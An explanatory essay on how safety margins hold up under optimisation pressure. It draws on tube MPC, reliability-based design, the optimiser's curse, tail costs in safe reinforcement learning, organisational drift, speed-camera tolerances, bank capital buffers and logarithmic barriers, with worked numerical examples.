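Model predictive control (MPC) handles such systems by replanning at every step. The controller predicts what will happen over the next several steps, finds the best sequence of inputs, and applies only the first. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) describes tube MPC, which adds protection against disturbances. The controller plans a path as if there were no disturbances, and a feedback rule steers the real system back towards that path, keeping it inside a band around the plan called the tube. Because the whole tube has to respect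 the limits, the planner works with limits tightened by the tube's size.

Suppose a disturbance can push the firm's load up or down by at most 0.4 per step, and the feedback rule removes half of any existing deviation at each step. After one step the load can be at most 0.4 from the plan. After two steps it can be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 away, and after three 0.7. The sum approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. In general, if a fraction a of the deviation remains after each step and the largest disturbance is w, the tightening after i steps is

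w(1 + a + a² + … + aⁱ⁻¹).

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) compares two common ways to tighten the limit. One tightens it at each step of the plan by the amount for that step, so the firm could plan for 9.6, then 9.4, then 9.3. The other applies the final amount at every step, so the planned load can't exceed 9.2. At a steady 9.2, the firm earns 141.7, the pressure is 10.8, and the load never exceeds 10 provided the disturbance stays within its bound.

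The guarantee no longer holds if that bound underestimates the disturbance. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) points out that overestimating the disturbance keeps the guarantee valid but makes the controller more cautious. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), which applies the method to a two-wheeled balancing robot, assumes a maximum disturbance of 0.075 volts on the motor input. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so no finite tube can contain all of them.

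A large disturbance can also leave no room to plan. If the firm's load has to stay between 0 and 10 and half of each deviation carries over, the tube takes up twice the largest disturbance at each end of the range. When the largest disturbance exceeds 2.5, no steady load is certain to stay within the limits. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) deals with the same problem in steering one spacecraft towards another. Its controller switches to a simpler one if any tightened range is empty. The design also tightens the limits on the thrusters, because correcting for disturbances uses part of their range.

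In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) let the controller learn about the system while running it. As the range of plausible models narrows, the tube shrinks and the planner can use some of the space it had to avoid. Worst-case margins of this kind also appear in safety filters, which correct an action before the system carries it out.

### Shift the limit, optimise again, repeat

The size of the error often depends on the design. If a firm's load varies by 5 per cent, the error is 0.5 at a load of 10 and 0.45 at a load of 9. To compute the right tightening, the designer must therefore know where the firm will settle, but that depends on the limit the designer sets.

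Recalculating the failure probability at every step of the optimisation solves this problem, but it made the satellite design study about a hundred times slower. Sequential optimisation and reliability assessment, or SORA, separates the optimisation from the reliability calculation. *Threshold Shift Method for Reliability-Based Design Optimization* (Goswami, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The designer optimises under an ordinary limit, calculates the reliability of the result, moves the limit accordingly, and repeats until the limit stops moving. For the firm, with a tightening of two standard deviations, the procedure works as follows.

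1. With a limit of 10 the firm settles at 10, where two standard deviations are 1. The limit moves to 9.
2. The firm settles at 9, where two standard deviations are 0.9. The limit moves to 9.1.
3. The firm settles at 9.1, where two standard deviations are 0.91. The limit moves to 9.09.

The limit converges to 10/1.1, or about 9.091, after a few reliability calculations. A designer who stopped after the first round would have tightened it slightly too much.

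When there are several limits, shifting one moves the design and changes how reliably it meets the others. SORA usually computes each shift separately. Goswami and colleagues argue that this can give poor designs, so they compute the shifts for all binding limits together. SORA's reliability calculation also relies on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when a constraint curves sharply.

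To save time, Goswami and colleagues replace the full engineering model with approximations fitted to a sample of its results. These approximations add errors of their own, and the optimiser tends to select designs that those errors make look better than they are.

### Why a searched design needs more margin

An execution error occurs after the firm has chosen its load, so it is as likely to be high as low, whereas a measurement error occurs before the choice and can influence it. An option whose cost is measured too low looks safer than it is, so an optimiser looking for high scores is more likely to choose it.

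Suppose the firm is choosing among many machine settings. It knows what each would earn, but it measures the load each would put on the machine with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The designer has tightened the limit by two standard deviations, from 10 to 9. Every setting produces a load of 10.5, one standard deviation over the true limit.

A setting passes only if its reading is at least three standard deviations too low, which happens with probability 0.00135. If the firm tests one setting, it will almost certainly reject it. With N settings and independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is

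1 − (1 − 0.00135)ᴺ.

That is 12.6 per cent for 100 settings and 74 per cent for 1,000, with the same margin and the same quality of measurement.

Having safe settings available does not necessarily make a violation less likely. Suppose 900 settings have a true load of 8 and another 100 have a true load of 10.5. On average, about 880 safe settings and 0.135 unsafe settings pass. Someone who picked a passing setting at random would violate the limit about 0.015 per cent of the time. The firm picks the passing setting that earns most, and a load of 10.5 earns more than a load of 8, so it chooses an unsafe setting whenever one passes. That happens 12.6 per cent of the time, about 800 times as often as with a random pick.

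The required margin grows slowly with the number of candidates. The probability that a normal error falls more than t standard deviations below zero is less than e^(−t²/2). With N candidates, the probability that at least one error does so is less than N·e^(−t²/2). This bound drops to 1 when t reaches √(2 ln N), and beyond that point it falls rapidly. The largest underestimate among N independent normal errors is therefore about

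σ√(2 ln N).

The formula is exact only in the limit of very large N. For 1,000 candidates it gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the largest underestimate averages 3.2.

| Candidates | Chance that a setting at 10.5 passes a limit of 9 | Size of the largest underestimate, σ√(2 ln N) | Margin for a 2.3% chance of passing any setting just over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | – | 2.0σ |
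| 100 | 12.6% | 3.0σ | 3.5σ |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3.7σ | 4.1σ |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 5.3σ | 5.5σ |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which every candidate lies just over the true limit. Going from one candidate to 1,000 roughly doubles the margin, from 1 to about 2. The firm then has to stop at a measured load of about 8, which costs it another 12 in earnings. The next thousandfold increase adds only 0.7 to the margin.

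The slow growth depends on the errors being normal. If the designer knows only their standard deviation, applying Cantelli's inequality to each of 100 candidates to keep the total chance of a false pass to 2 per cent requires a margin of about 71 standard deviations. The growth also depends on how independent the errors are. If one faulty sensor shifts every reading by the same amount, testing more settings does not increase the largest error. Similar designs also tend to have similar errors, so an algorithm that tries a million of them may have far fewer than a million independent chances to find a mistake. The formula is a useful guide to how search increases the required margin, but it is seldom exact for a real design.

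The effect is well known for overestimated benefits. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value has been overestimated, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the "optimizer's curse", a name it takes from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Aggressive search can increase the error by moving into regions where the estimates are less reliable. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces related ideas to the 1970s and argues that modern methods greatly aggravate the problem, because they choose among complex policies that use detailed individual data to assign actions.

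Safe reinforcement learning has the same problem with costs. Many algorithms use a critic, a network that predicts the future cost of each action. When some methods are over budget, they update the critic using the lowest predicted cost among the next possible actions. If ten actions have the same true cost, the lowest of their ten predictions is about 1.5 standard deviations too low, even if each prediction is correct on average. Training the critic on this low figure spreads the error to its predictions for earlier states. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found consistent and significant underestimates across several algorithms and environments, and attributed the frequent constraint violations during training to them.

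Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) note in *SGPC* that consistently underestimating cost raises the effective limit. If the firm's predictor always reads 1 too low, a limit of 10 works like a limit of 11. Their algorithm compares predicted costs with those of recent episodes and subtracts the average difference. This correction, which they describe as a heuristic, cannot remove errors that differ between actions. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead replaces the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound, using several predictors that learn independently. This tightens the constraint most for actions whose costs are most uncertain, which are also most likely to look safe by mistake.

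### A margin that covers random designs but not chosen ones

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of selection in three simulated engineering problems: a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. Each problem had one constraint that only a slow simulator could evaluate, such as a minimum pressure at every junction in the water network. The optimiser used a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to simulator data.

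Conformal prediction sets the margin without assuming any particular shape for the error distribution. It compares the surrogate's predictions with the simulator's results on a fresh random sample of designs, then picks a margin large enough to cover the error in about 90 per cent of cases. The guarantee applies to another design drawn at random from the same source, so it may not hold for one that an optimiser chooses.

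Without a margin, the optimiser's designs violated the true constraint in 48.8 per cent of cases for the reactor, 36.6 per cent for the plant and 50.7 per cent for the network. With the margin, the figures were 48.5, 35.2 and 48.5 per cent.

A second experiment, on the reactor and the plant, tested directly whether the margin covered the surrogate's error. In all 30 runs, it did so for at least 89.5 per cent of random designs. For the optimiser's choices, coverage fell below 90 per cent in 26 runs and was 17 per cent in the worst. Because the surrogate might have been poor near the boundary, where optimisers usually settle, Thind and colleagues also tested random designs equally close to it. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower for the optimiser's choices than for these designs. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the boundary, coverage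 of its choices rose to 100 per cent in 28 of the 30 runs.

They also prove that a margin that covers most random designs puts no upper bound on how often chosen designs violate the constraint. Suppose a design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the surrogate ignores u and requires v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers 90 per cent of random designs and tightens the surrogate's limit to v ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that gains from raising either number then picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true limit. A margin of 0.99 covers 99 per cent of random designs, and the optimiser still breaks the limit, although by only 0.01.

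In the experiments, raising the target coverage from 90 to 99 per cent protected the chosen designs for one type of surrogate, but made their objective values about 20 to 26 per cent worse. With a neural-network surrogate, coverage still fell short of the target.

Their remedy is to test the margin on the designs that the optimiser returns. They run the optimiser on 300 new objectives, check each result in the simulator, and accept the margin if at most 19 violate the constraint. Passing this test supports a claim that the true violation rate is at most 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence across all 40 margins in the study. None of the 22 accepted margins that they checked on fresh objectives had a violation rate above 5 per cent. The eight rejected margins that they checked had rates between 13 and 20 per cent.

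Choosing and certifying a margin in this way took 1,800 simulator runs at a single cost setting. The certificate covers only the solver and mix of objectives used in the test. A stronger optimiser needs a new certificate because it may find errors that the old one missed.

### Stricter budgets for robots

In reinforcement learning, tightening the budget often means lowering the permitted average cost. Whether this protects against the worst episodes depends on how the cost is distributed across episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the measure that Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed for engineering design.

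The cost budget was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if the ten most costly episodes averaged no more than 25. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, which is within the budget, but it is not tail-safe because its ten most costly episodes average 100.

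They first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks in which a simulated robot must reach targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Fan and colleagues tested their boundary-seeking algorithm on one of these tasks, PointGoal1.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
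| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

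No policy was tail-safe. Every policy except CPO on PointGoal1 also exceeded the budget on average, so those failures were visible without looking at the tail. CPO on PointGoal1 earned little reward, and its worst episodes still had costs more than five times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. One pursued reward only in states it predicted to be safe. Another showed the robot its remaining cost budget and penalised it for exceeding that budget. A third increased the penalty on cost in response to the worst recent episodes, and a fourth predicted the whole distribution of future costs for each action. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the robots stopped doing the task before they became safe. Return fell towards zero, while the worst-decile cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130.

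Tangri and Calliess found a less severe version of this trade-off in their reimplementation of PointGoal1. With a cost limit of 100 and a permitted violation rate of 2 per cent, their method exceeded the limit in 1.1 per cent of episodes on average, but earned a reward of only 4.0, compared with 69.0 for a policy trained without a constraint.

Stricter budgets worked much better in locomotion, where simulated robots earn reward for running but incur a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed threshold. Tetteh and Fleming trained two standard algorithms with internal budgets of 25, 10 and 5, then judged all the resulting policies against the original budget of 25. The last two columns below show the highest-return policy that was tail-safe.

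| Task | Algorithm | Return at budget 25 | Worst-decile cost at budget 25 | Return of tail-safe policy | Its internal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 597 | 1,693 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146 | 581 | none found | – |
| Hopper | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,164 | 97 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | 517 | 18 | 1,319 | 5 |

The results at a budget of 25 are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, for instance, had at least one unsafe run despite its average of 18. The policies with lower budgets each come from a single run, so they show that a stricter budget can produce a safe and useful policy, but not how reliably it does so.

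Tetteh and Fleming also built a controller, OQ-SAC, that penalises the highest predicted costs and explores optimistically. It was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, with returns of 2,868, 877 and 2,656, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. It was not tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, its policies were still safe when either the focus on high costs or the optimistic exploration was removed. A method that assumed normally distributed costs was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but had a worst-decile cost of about 180 on Hopper.

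Tetteh and Fleming propose that a stricter budget can favour safe, rewarding behaviour only if the policy can produce it reliably. In a further test with OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode was within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7 per cent of the total. A runner can slow down slightly and still earn most of its reward, whereas the hazards in a navigation task may lie where the robot needs to go.

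They tested this idea by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst-decile cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and the cost reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. Its return was slightly negative and its worst-decile cost was 116, although 94 per cent of its episodes were safe. Each setting had only one training run, and none was tail-safe. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. At least one method made the tail safe on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

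A low enough average budget can guarantee a safe tail. Costs are never negative, so the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed ten times the overall average. A policy with an average cost of 2.5 or less therefore has a worst-decile cost of at most 25. OQ-SAC came close to this bound on PointPush1, another navigation task, where its average cost was 20 and its worst-decile cost was about 204 (the ratio slightly exceeds ten because of rounding). Nearly all the cost therefore came from the worst tenth of episodes. The internal budgets of 10 and 5 were too loose to guarantee a safe tail, so their success depended on how costs were distributed in locomotion.

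### When tightening is enough

Tightening works best when the error has a reliable bound or a well-tested distribution, and when the designer has either limited the search or tested the margin on the optimiser's own choices. It also needs options that remain safe after tightening and still score well. Theories of safe learning often assume some of these conditions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one policy that keeps its expected cost below the budget by some margin under every model of the system that is plausible at the start, because a learner cannot begin safely without one.

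Tightening a limit against every plausible error can rule out too many policies. Vignola and colleagues instead sample a finite number of plausible models and require the policy to meet the budget in each. As the robot collects data, the models become more alike and better policies become available. Their proof of safety may need a very large number of models, but they report that far fewer were enough in practice. With fewer models, the method is less cautious, but the evidence for its safety comes more from experiments than from the proof.

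Tightening a constraint does not remove the pressure on the load, and it gives the optimiser a second quantity to influence, the estimated measurement error. At a load of 9 the pressure is 11, and the tightening is twice the estimated standard deviation, so lowering that estimate is worth 22 per unit. If the firm persuades the designer that the standard deviation is 0.4 when it is really 0.5, it earns 2.2 more, as much as it would from really reducing the error, but its violation rate rises to 5.5 per cent. The designer therefore needs a measurement of the error that the firm cannot influence.

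## Does a margin survive once everyone can see it?

A designer tells the firm to stop at 9 because the machine's true limit is 10. If the firm knows both limits, it also knows that using the unit of load between them would earn another 10.5. Whether it uses that unit depends largely on where the penalty starts, assuming the penalty is large enough to outweigh any gain from crossing that point.

| Penalty starts above | Lines the firm knows | Firm settles at | Margin |
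|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 10 | 10 | Used up |
| 10 | 9 only | 9 | Intact while the firm believes that the penalty starts at 9 |
| 9 | 9 and 10 | 9 | Intact, but the firm will not use it in an emergency either |

A smaller penalty may not protect the margin. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine for any load between 9 and 10 must be at least 105 to cancel the gain of 10.5.

A heavy penalty at the inner line can make the firm stop even earlier, adding its own margin to the designer's. If its load varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 and it pays 111 whenever the load exceeds 9, its best target is 8.

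### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how organisations use up margins that nobody enforces. He pictures everyday work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the organisation towards the safety boundary. People vary how they work in small ways, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and so discover which changes save money or effort. Safety campaigns counteract the movement towards the safety boundary, but only while they last.

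Margins are especially vulnerable when a system has several layers of protection, because weakening one layer has no visible effect. Suppose the machine's limit of 10 depends on regular maintenance. The load is only 9, so the maintenance team thinks it is safe to skip some checks, which lowers the true limit to 9.4. The operators still believe the limit is 10, so they raise the load to 9.6. Either change alone would leave a margin of 0.4, but together they put the machine 0.2 over its limit.

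Rasmussen's main evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, where a ferry capsized. For Zeebrugge, he traces separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each department was trying to save money or time, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'. He also cites studies in which road users' behaviour offset the benefits of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths.

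The disasters show that drift can happen, but not how often, because inquiries follow accidents and leave out organisations that faced the same pressures and kept their margins. The general model is also hard to refute because it gives no units for the pressures and no general method for locating the boundary in advance. Whether or not an organisation drifts, the model can explain the result afterwards by treating either cost pressure or the safety campaign as the stronger force. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the model into a computer simulation and reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described, which shows that his assumptions can produce drift, but not that they hold in real organisations. A proper test would track the margins of many comparable sites over several years, including sites that never had an accident.

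Rasmussen recommended showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it, rather than hiding it or widening the margin. He expected people to adapt to a wider margin, and argued that his approach may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. His advice makes most sense where people can control their position precisely and recover from mistakes. A firm whose load varies by 0.5 would still exceed its limit about 27 per cent of the time if it aimed for 9.7, even if it knew exactly where the limit was.

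### Speed limits and the tolerance above them

Speeding offers better measurements, because researchers can compare drivers' speeds with both the posted limit and the penalties. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) uses data from German roads with a limit of 100 km/h, where fines rise in steps. Before setting the fine, the police subtract 3 per cent from the measured speed, with some rounding, to discourage appeals. In a survey of about 1,000 people, the most common answer about each of five steps in the schedule was correct, but only about a third knew the exact deduction rule.

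The researchers used about 290,000 speed measurements from single-lane roads and 155,000 speeding tickets from the Autobahn. They fitted a smooth curve to the speeds and counted the extra drivers at or just below each step. The table gives this excess as a percentage of the average number of drivers the curve predicts for each 1 km/h of speed.

| Step, km/h over the limit | Road | Excess drivers |
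|---|---|---|
| 0 (the posted limit) | Single-lane | No visible excess |
| 10 | Single-lane | 5%, not statistically significant |
| 15 | Single-lane | 17% |
| 20 | Autobahn | Positive but imprecise |
| 25 | Autobahn | 36% |
| 30 | Autobahn | 42% |
| 40 and above | Autobahn | None detected |

Drivers clustered at some of the speeds where the fine increases, but not at the posted limit, where fines legally begin. The first fine is only 10 euros, and the police often did not collect it. In 86 per cent of the Autobahn sessions, they issued tickets only from 116 km/h after the deduction, because smaller fines were not worth the administrative cost. The cluster at 15 km/h over the limit lies just below that threshold. However, it comes from single-lane roads in a different state, and the published fine also rises at that point, so the drivers may have been responding to either the ticketing threshold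 or the higher fine.

The clusters are small, and most drivers were not at any of the steps. Traxler and colleagues point out that it is hard to aim for an exact speed because speedometers differ and many drivers misjudge the deduction. Larger fines did reduce speeding. After Germany raised the fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit in 2009, the share of vehicles doing so fell by about a quarter.

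Drivers cannot aim for a threshold they do not know. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied 26 million car journeys through speed-camera zones in a town near Prague. The police ticketed only cars travelling at least 14 km/h over the limit, but never announced this tolerance. The study compared cars just above and just below the threshold, and found that a ticket reduced the share of journeys above the posted limit from 30 to 20 per cent. The effect lasted for at least two years. Most of this reduction came from journeys that shifted to just below the limit, and drivers did not gather below the secret threshold. The exception was a group of repeat offenders, who slowed only slightly after their first ticket and then received another.

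Finnish authorities lowered the speed-camera threshold on a rural road from 20 to 4 km/h over the limit and told the public. *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*, by Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, compared that road with a control road before and after the change. Average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points. According to slides from the road-safety organisation ETSC (2010), the share of speeding vehicles fell by about half, and the number of offences the police processed did not rise. Average speed fell by far less than the 16 km/h cut in the threshold, so most drivers had probably not been using the whole tolerance. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the lower threshold and the publicity because they were introduced together.

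### Banks that will not use their buffers

Banks have the opposite problem, in that they seem reluctant to use a margin their regulators created for crises. A bank's capital, mainly shareholders' money, absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The rules set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. New lending lowers the ratio towards that minimum.

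After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added capital buffers above the minimum in Basel III. A bank with a 4.5 per cent minimum and a 2.5 per cent buffer should normally hold at least 7 per cent. In a crisis it may fall below 7 per cent to absorb losses and keep lending, but the rules then restrict its dividends, bonuses and some other payments to investors. Banks are therefore penalised for using the buffer, even though regulators want them to use it when necessary.

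The 2020 pandemic was the first major chance to see whether banks would draw on their capital buffers. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) brings together several studies of banks' headroom, meaning the capital they hold above both the minimum and the buffers. Berróspide and colleagues matched 16 US banking groups with about 54,000 borrowers. Banks with below-median headroom held back lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to their peers, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end a lending relationship.

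In the euro area, Couaillier and colleagues found that the quarter of banks with the least headroom reduced credit to companies by about 3.5 points relative to other banks. A related European Central Bank analysis controlled for companies' demand for credit, the quality of banks' assets and public support, and found a reduction of 3.2 points. Companies that relied on these banks had 2.5 per cent less total borrowing than other companies, so other lenders did not fully replace the lost credit. But Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship in a broad set of US banks.

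The Committee's own analysis covered 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions from 2017 to mid-2021. Banks with more headroom increased their lending faster, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for features such as size and profitability. Adding those controls also reduced the sample to 126 banks. The pandemic was a weak test because governments supported borrowers and regulators relaxed capital rules, so few banks needed their buffers. IFR, a financial news service, quoted the Committee's judgement in 2021 that the framework "has not yet been clearly tested".

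Many banks did cross the line set by an older US rule during the financial crisis. The rule classes a bank as well capitalised only if its total capital ratio is at least 10 per cent, and supervisors impose tighter restrictions below that. In late 2005, banks were bunched just above 10 per cent. The Basel Committee compared 325 banks that fell to between 8 and 10 per cent in 2008–10 with 596 that came within half a percentage point of the line but stayed above it. The first group had increased their loans faster before the crisis, but their lending then shrank and stayed weaker for an extended period. A placebo comparison around 12 per cent, where no rule applies, found no such difference during and after the crisis. The banks that crossed the line may still have been weaker in ways the analysis missed, but the placebo result makes it more likely that the line itself affected lending.

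In a study of 70 euro-area banks, the banks' target capital ratios responded as much to buffer requirements as to the minimum, and also responded to supervisory guidance that carries no automatic payout restrictions. Banks thus appear to treat the top of the buffer as a limit and hold extra capital above it. The Committee found that this extra capital was larger at banks that could use less of their official buffer without breaching another rule.

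Several explanations could account for their reluctance:

- Investors may see a bank that enters its buffer as being in trouble. Banks with more headroom had a lower cost of equity and cheaper insurance against default, but investors may simply be right that banks with less capital are riskier.
- Banks may want to protect their payouts. Among 70 large international banks, those with stable dividends and little headroom increased their capital ratios more than their peers. However, the Committee found no significant sign that headroom mattered more for lending where payout restrictions were stricter.
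- Another limit may bind first. Banks also have to meet a leverage ratio, which ignores how risky their assets are. About 10 per cent of 144 banks could not have used any of their buffer without breaching it, although the average bank could have used 73 per cent.
- Banks may be unsure how large their losses will become. The Committee did not test this explanation.

Payout restrictions cannot be the whole explanation, because banks also respond to guidance that does not trigger those restrictions. The evidence does not show how much of the remaining response comes from investors, supervisors or ordinary caution.

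Since 2017, supervisors in eight of 20 jurisdictions have reported 26 banks that entered their buffers. Most appeared to be small, and most entered because of losses or other setbacks rather than by choice. Half stayed for no more than eight and a half months. Four later went into resolution, the procedure for handling a failing bank, so investors have some reason to treat entry as a bad sign.

### Who can move the lines?

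An optimiser that cannot profit from breaking a limit may still try to get the limit changed. Rasmussen's map of the causes of tanker and ferry accidents includes shipowners' influence on classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and the shipping industry's influence on legislators during the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition weakened the insurers and national authorities that might have resisted. If the firm had similar influence over its inspector, it could get the official limit relaxed and use up the margin while still complying.

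When people can see a tolerance, they tend to argue about where it should end. ERR News' *Police to relax speed camera fine threshold* reports that Estonian police proposed a higher threshold as an alternative to a parliamentary plan for warning signs before speed cameras. About half of the violations were only 2 to 3 km/h over the limit, and a member of parliament argued that fining so many drivers no longer had much to do with road safety. That may be reasonable for small excesses, but if drivers learn the new threshold and aim for it, the next group of violations will lie just above it, and people can make the same argument again.

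Bank regulators sometimes relax capital requirements in a crisis. Before the pandemic, eight jurisdictions had set or announced a countercyclical buffer, a capital requirement that authorities can vary with economic risk. Seven of them reduced it or cancelled a planned increase when the pandemic began. The Basel Committee found that cuts in capital requirements generally helped banks to keep lending, although the evidence for this buffer was weaker. Lowering a requirement may therefore work better than asking banks to fall below it.

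But a margin that authorities release in emergencies gives the optimiser a reason to seek an emergency. If the inspector lets the firm run at 10 whenever demand is exceptional, the firm gains 10.5 each time demand is classed as exceptional. As with the error estimate behind a tightened limit, the firm must not be able to influence the measure of demand. The inspector also needs a rule for when the limit goes back to 9.

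## Does a logarithmic barrier keep the optimiser away?

A fixed margin moves the limit and leaves the objective alone. A logarithmic barrier leaves the limit alone and adds a penalty to the objective, which grows without bound as the gap shrinks to zero. The optimiser then maximises

f(x) + μ log(b − x),

where log is the natural logarithm and the positive number μ sets the strength of the barrier. Only loads below b are possible, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A designer who trains a policy can write this penalty into its objective. An independent firm would have to pay it as a fee.

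The stopping point depends on two rates.

1. A little more load adds to earnings at the rate f′(x), the slope of f, which is the pressure at that load.
2. It also narrows the gap, which lowers the barrier term at the rate μ/(b − x).
3. The optimiser stops where the two rates are equal, so f′(x) = μ/(b − x).
4. Rearranging gives gap = μ / pressure.

At a gap of s, the firm's pressure is 10 + s, so it settles where s(10 + s) = μ. When μ = 11, the gap is 1, so the firm runs at 9, earns 139.5 and faces a pressure of 11, just as it does with a fixed margin of 1.

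### A gap that depends on the incentive

The two methods give different results once the firm's earnings change. The table keeps μ at 11 and multiplies the earnings. The last column assumes that the actual load varies around the chosen one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Earnings multiplied by | Load with a margin of 1 | Load with the barrier | Gap with the barrier | Violation rate with the barrier |
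|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 9.48 | 0.52 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.89 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 100 | 9 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 49% |

To keep a gap of 1 when earnings grow tenfold, the designer has to raise μ to 110. Setting a barrier, like setting a charge, therefore requires some knowledge of what the optimiser stands to gain. Underestimating that gain has milder consequences with a barrier, though. A charge of 15 per unit above the limit let the firm with tenfold earnings run at 18.5, whereas no finite incentive makes the firm choose a load beyond the barrier.

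The penalty is infinite at the limit, but it rises slowly as the gap shrinks. With μ = 11, each tenfold reduction in the gap adds about 25 to the penalty, so going from a gap of 1 to a gap of one millionth adds 152. An optimiser offered a one-off reward of 150 for running that close would still gain by doing so, because the extra load adds another 10.5 to the reward and the total exceeds the added penalty.

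A barrier also affects firms that would never reach the limit. If the machine could bear 25, a margin of 1 would change nothing, but a barrier with μ = 11 would move the firm from 20 to 18.35 and cost it 1.4 in earnings.

The barrier offsets the firm's gain from adding load, but it does not reduce what the firm would gain from a higher official limit. The penalty depends on the limit b, so a small increase in b raises the firm's total score at the rate μ/(b − x), which is 11 at a load of 9. The rate is the same under a fixed margin of 1.

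### The central path leads to the limit

Mathematicians developed the barrier to solve constrained problems, not to keep a lasting gap from the constraints. An interior-point method solves the problem with a large μ, lowers μ, and solves it again, starting from the previous answer. The solutions for all values of μ form the central path.

| μ | Load | Gap | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
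| 24 | 8 | 2 | 22 |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 1.1 | 9.891 | 0.109 | 1.094 |
| 0.11 | 9.989 | 0.011 | 0.1099 |

The path ends at 10, where the firm would have settled without a barrier. The classical method therefore approaches the boundary from the inside, and a gap remains only if μ is held above zero.

In every row the firm loses slightly less than μ. This holds for any concave objective with a convex constraint:

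1. Let x₀ be the optimiser's choice with the barrier, and let λ = μ/(b − x₀) be the rate at which the barrier penalises extra load there.
2. A constant charge of λ per unit of load would have the same effect at x₀. Because the problem is concave, x₀ is therefore also the best choice for the objective f(x) + λ(b − x).
3. At x₀ that objective equals f(x₀) + μ, because λ(b − x₀) = μ.
4. For any load x within the limit, λ(b − x) is not negative. So f(x) is at most f(x) + λ(b − x), which is at most f(x₀) + μ.

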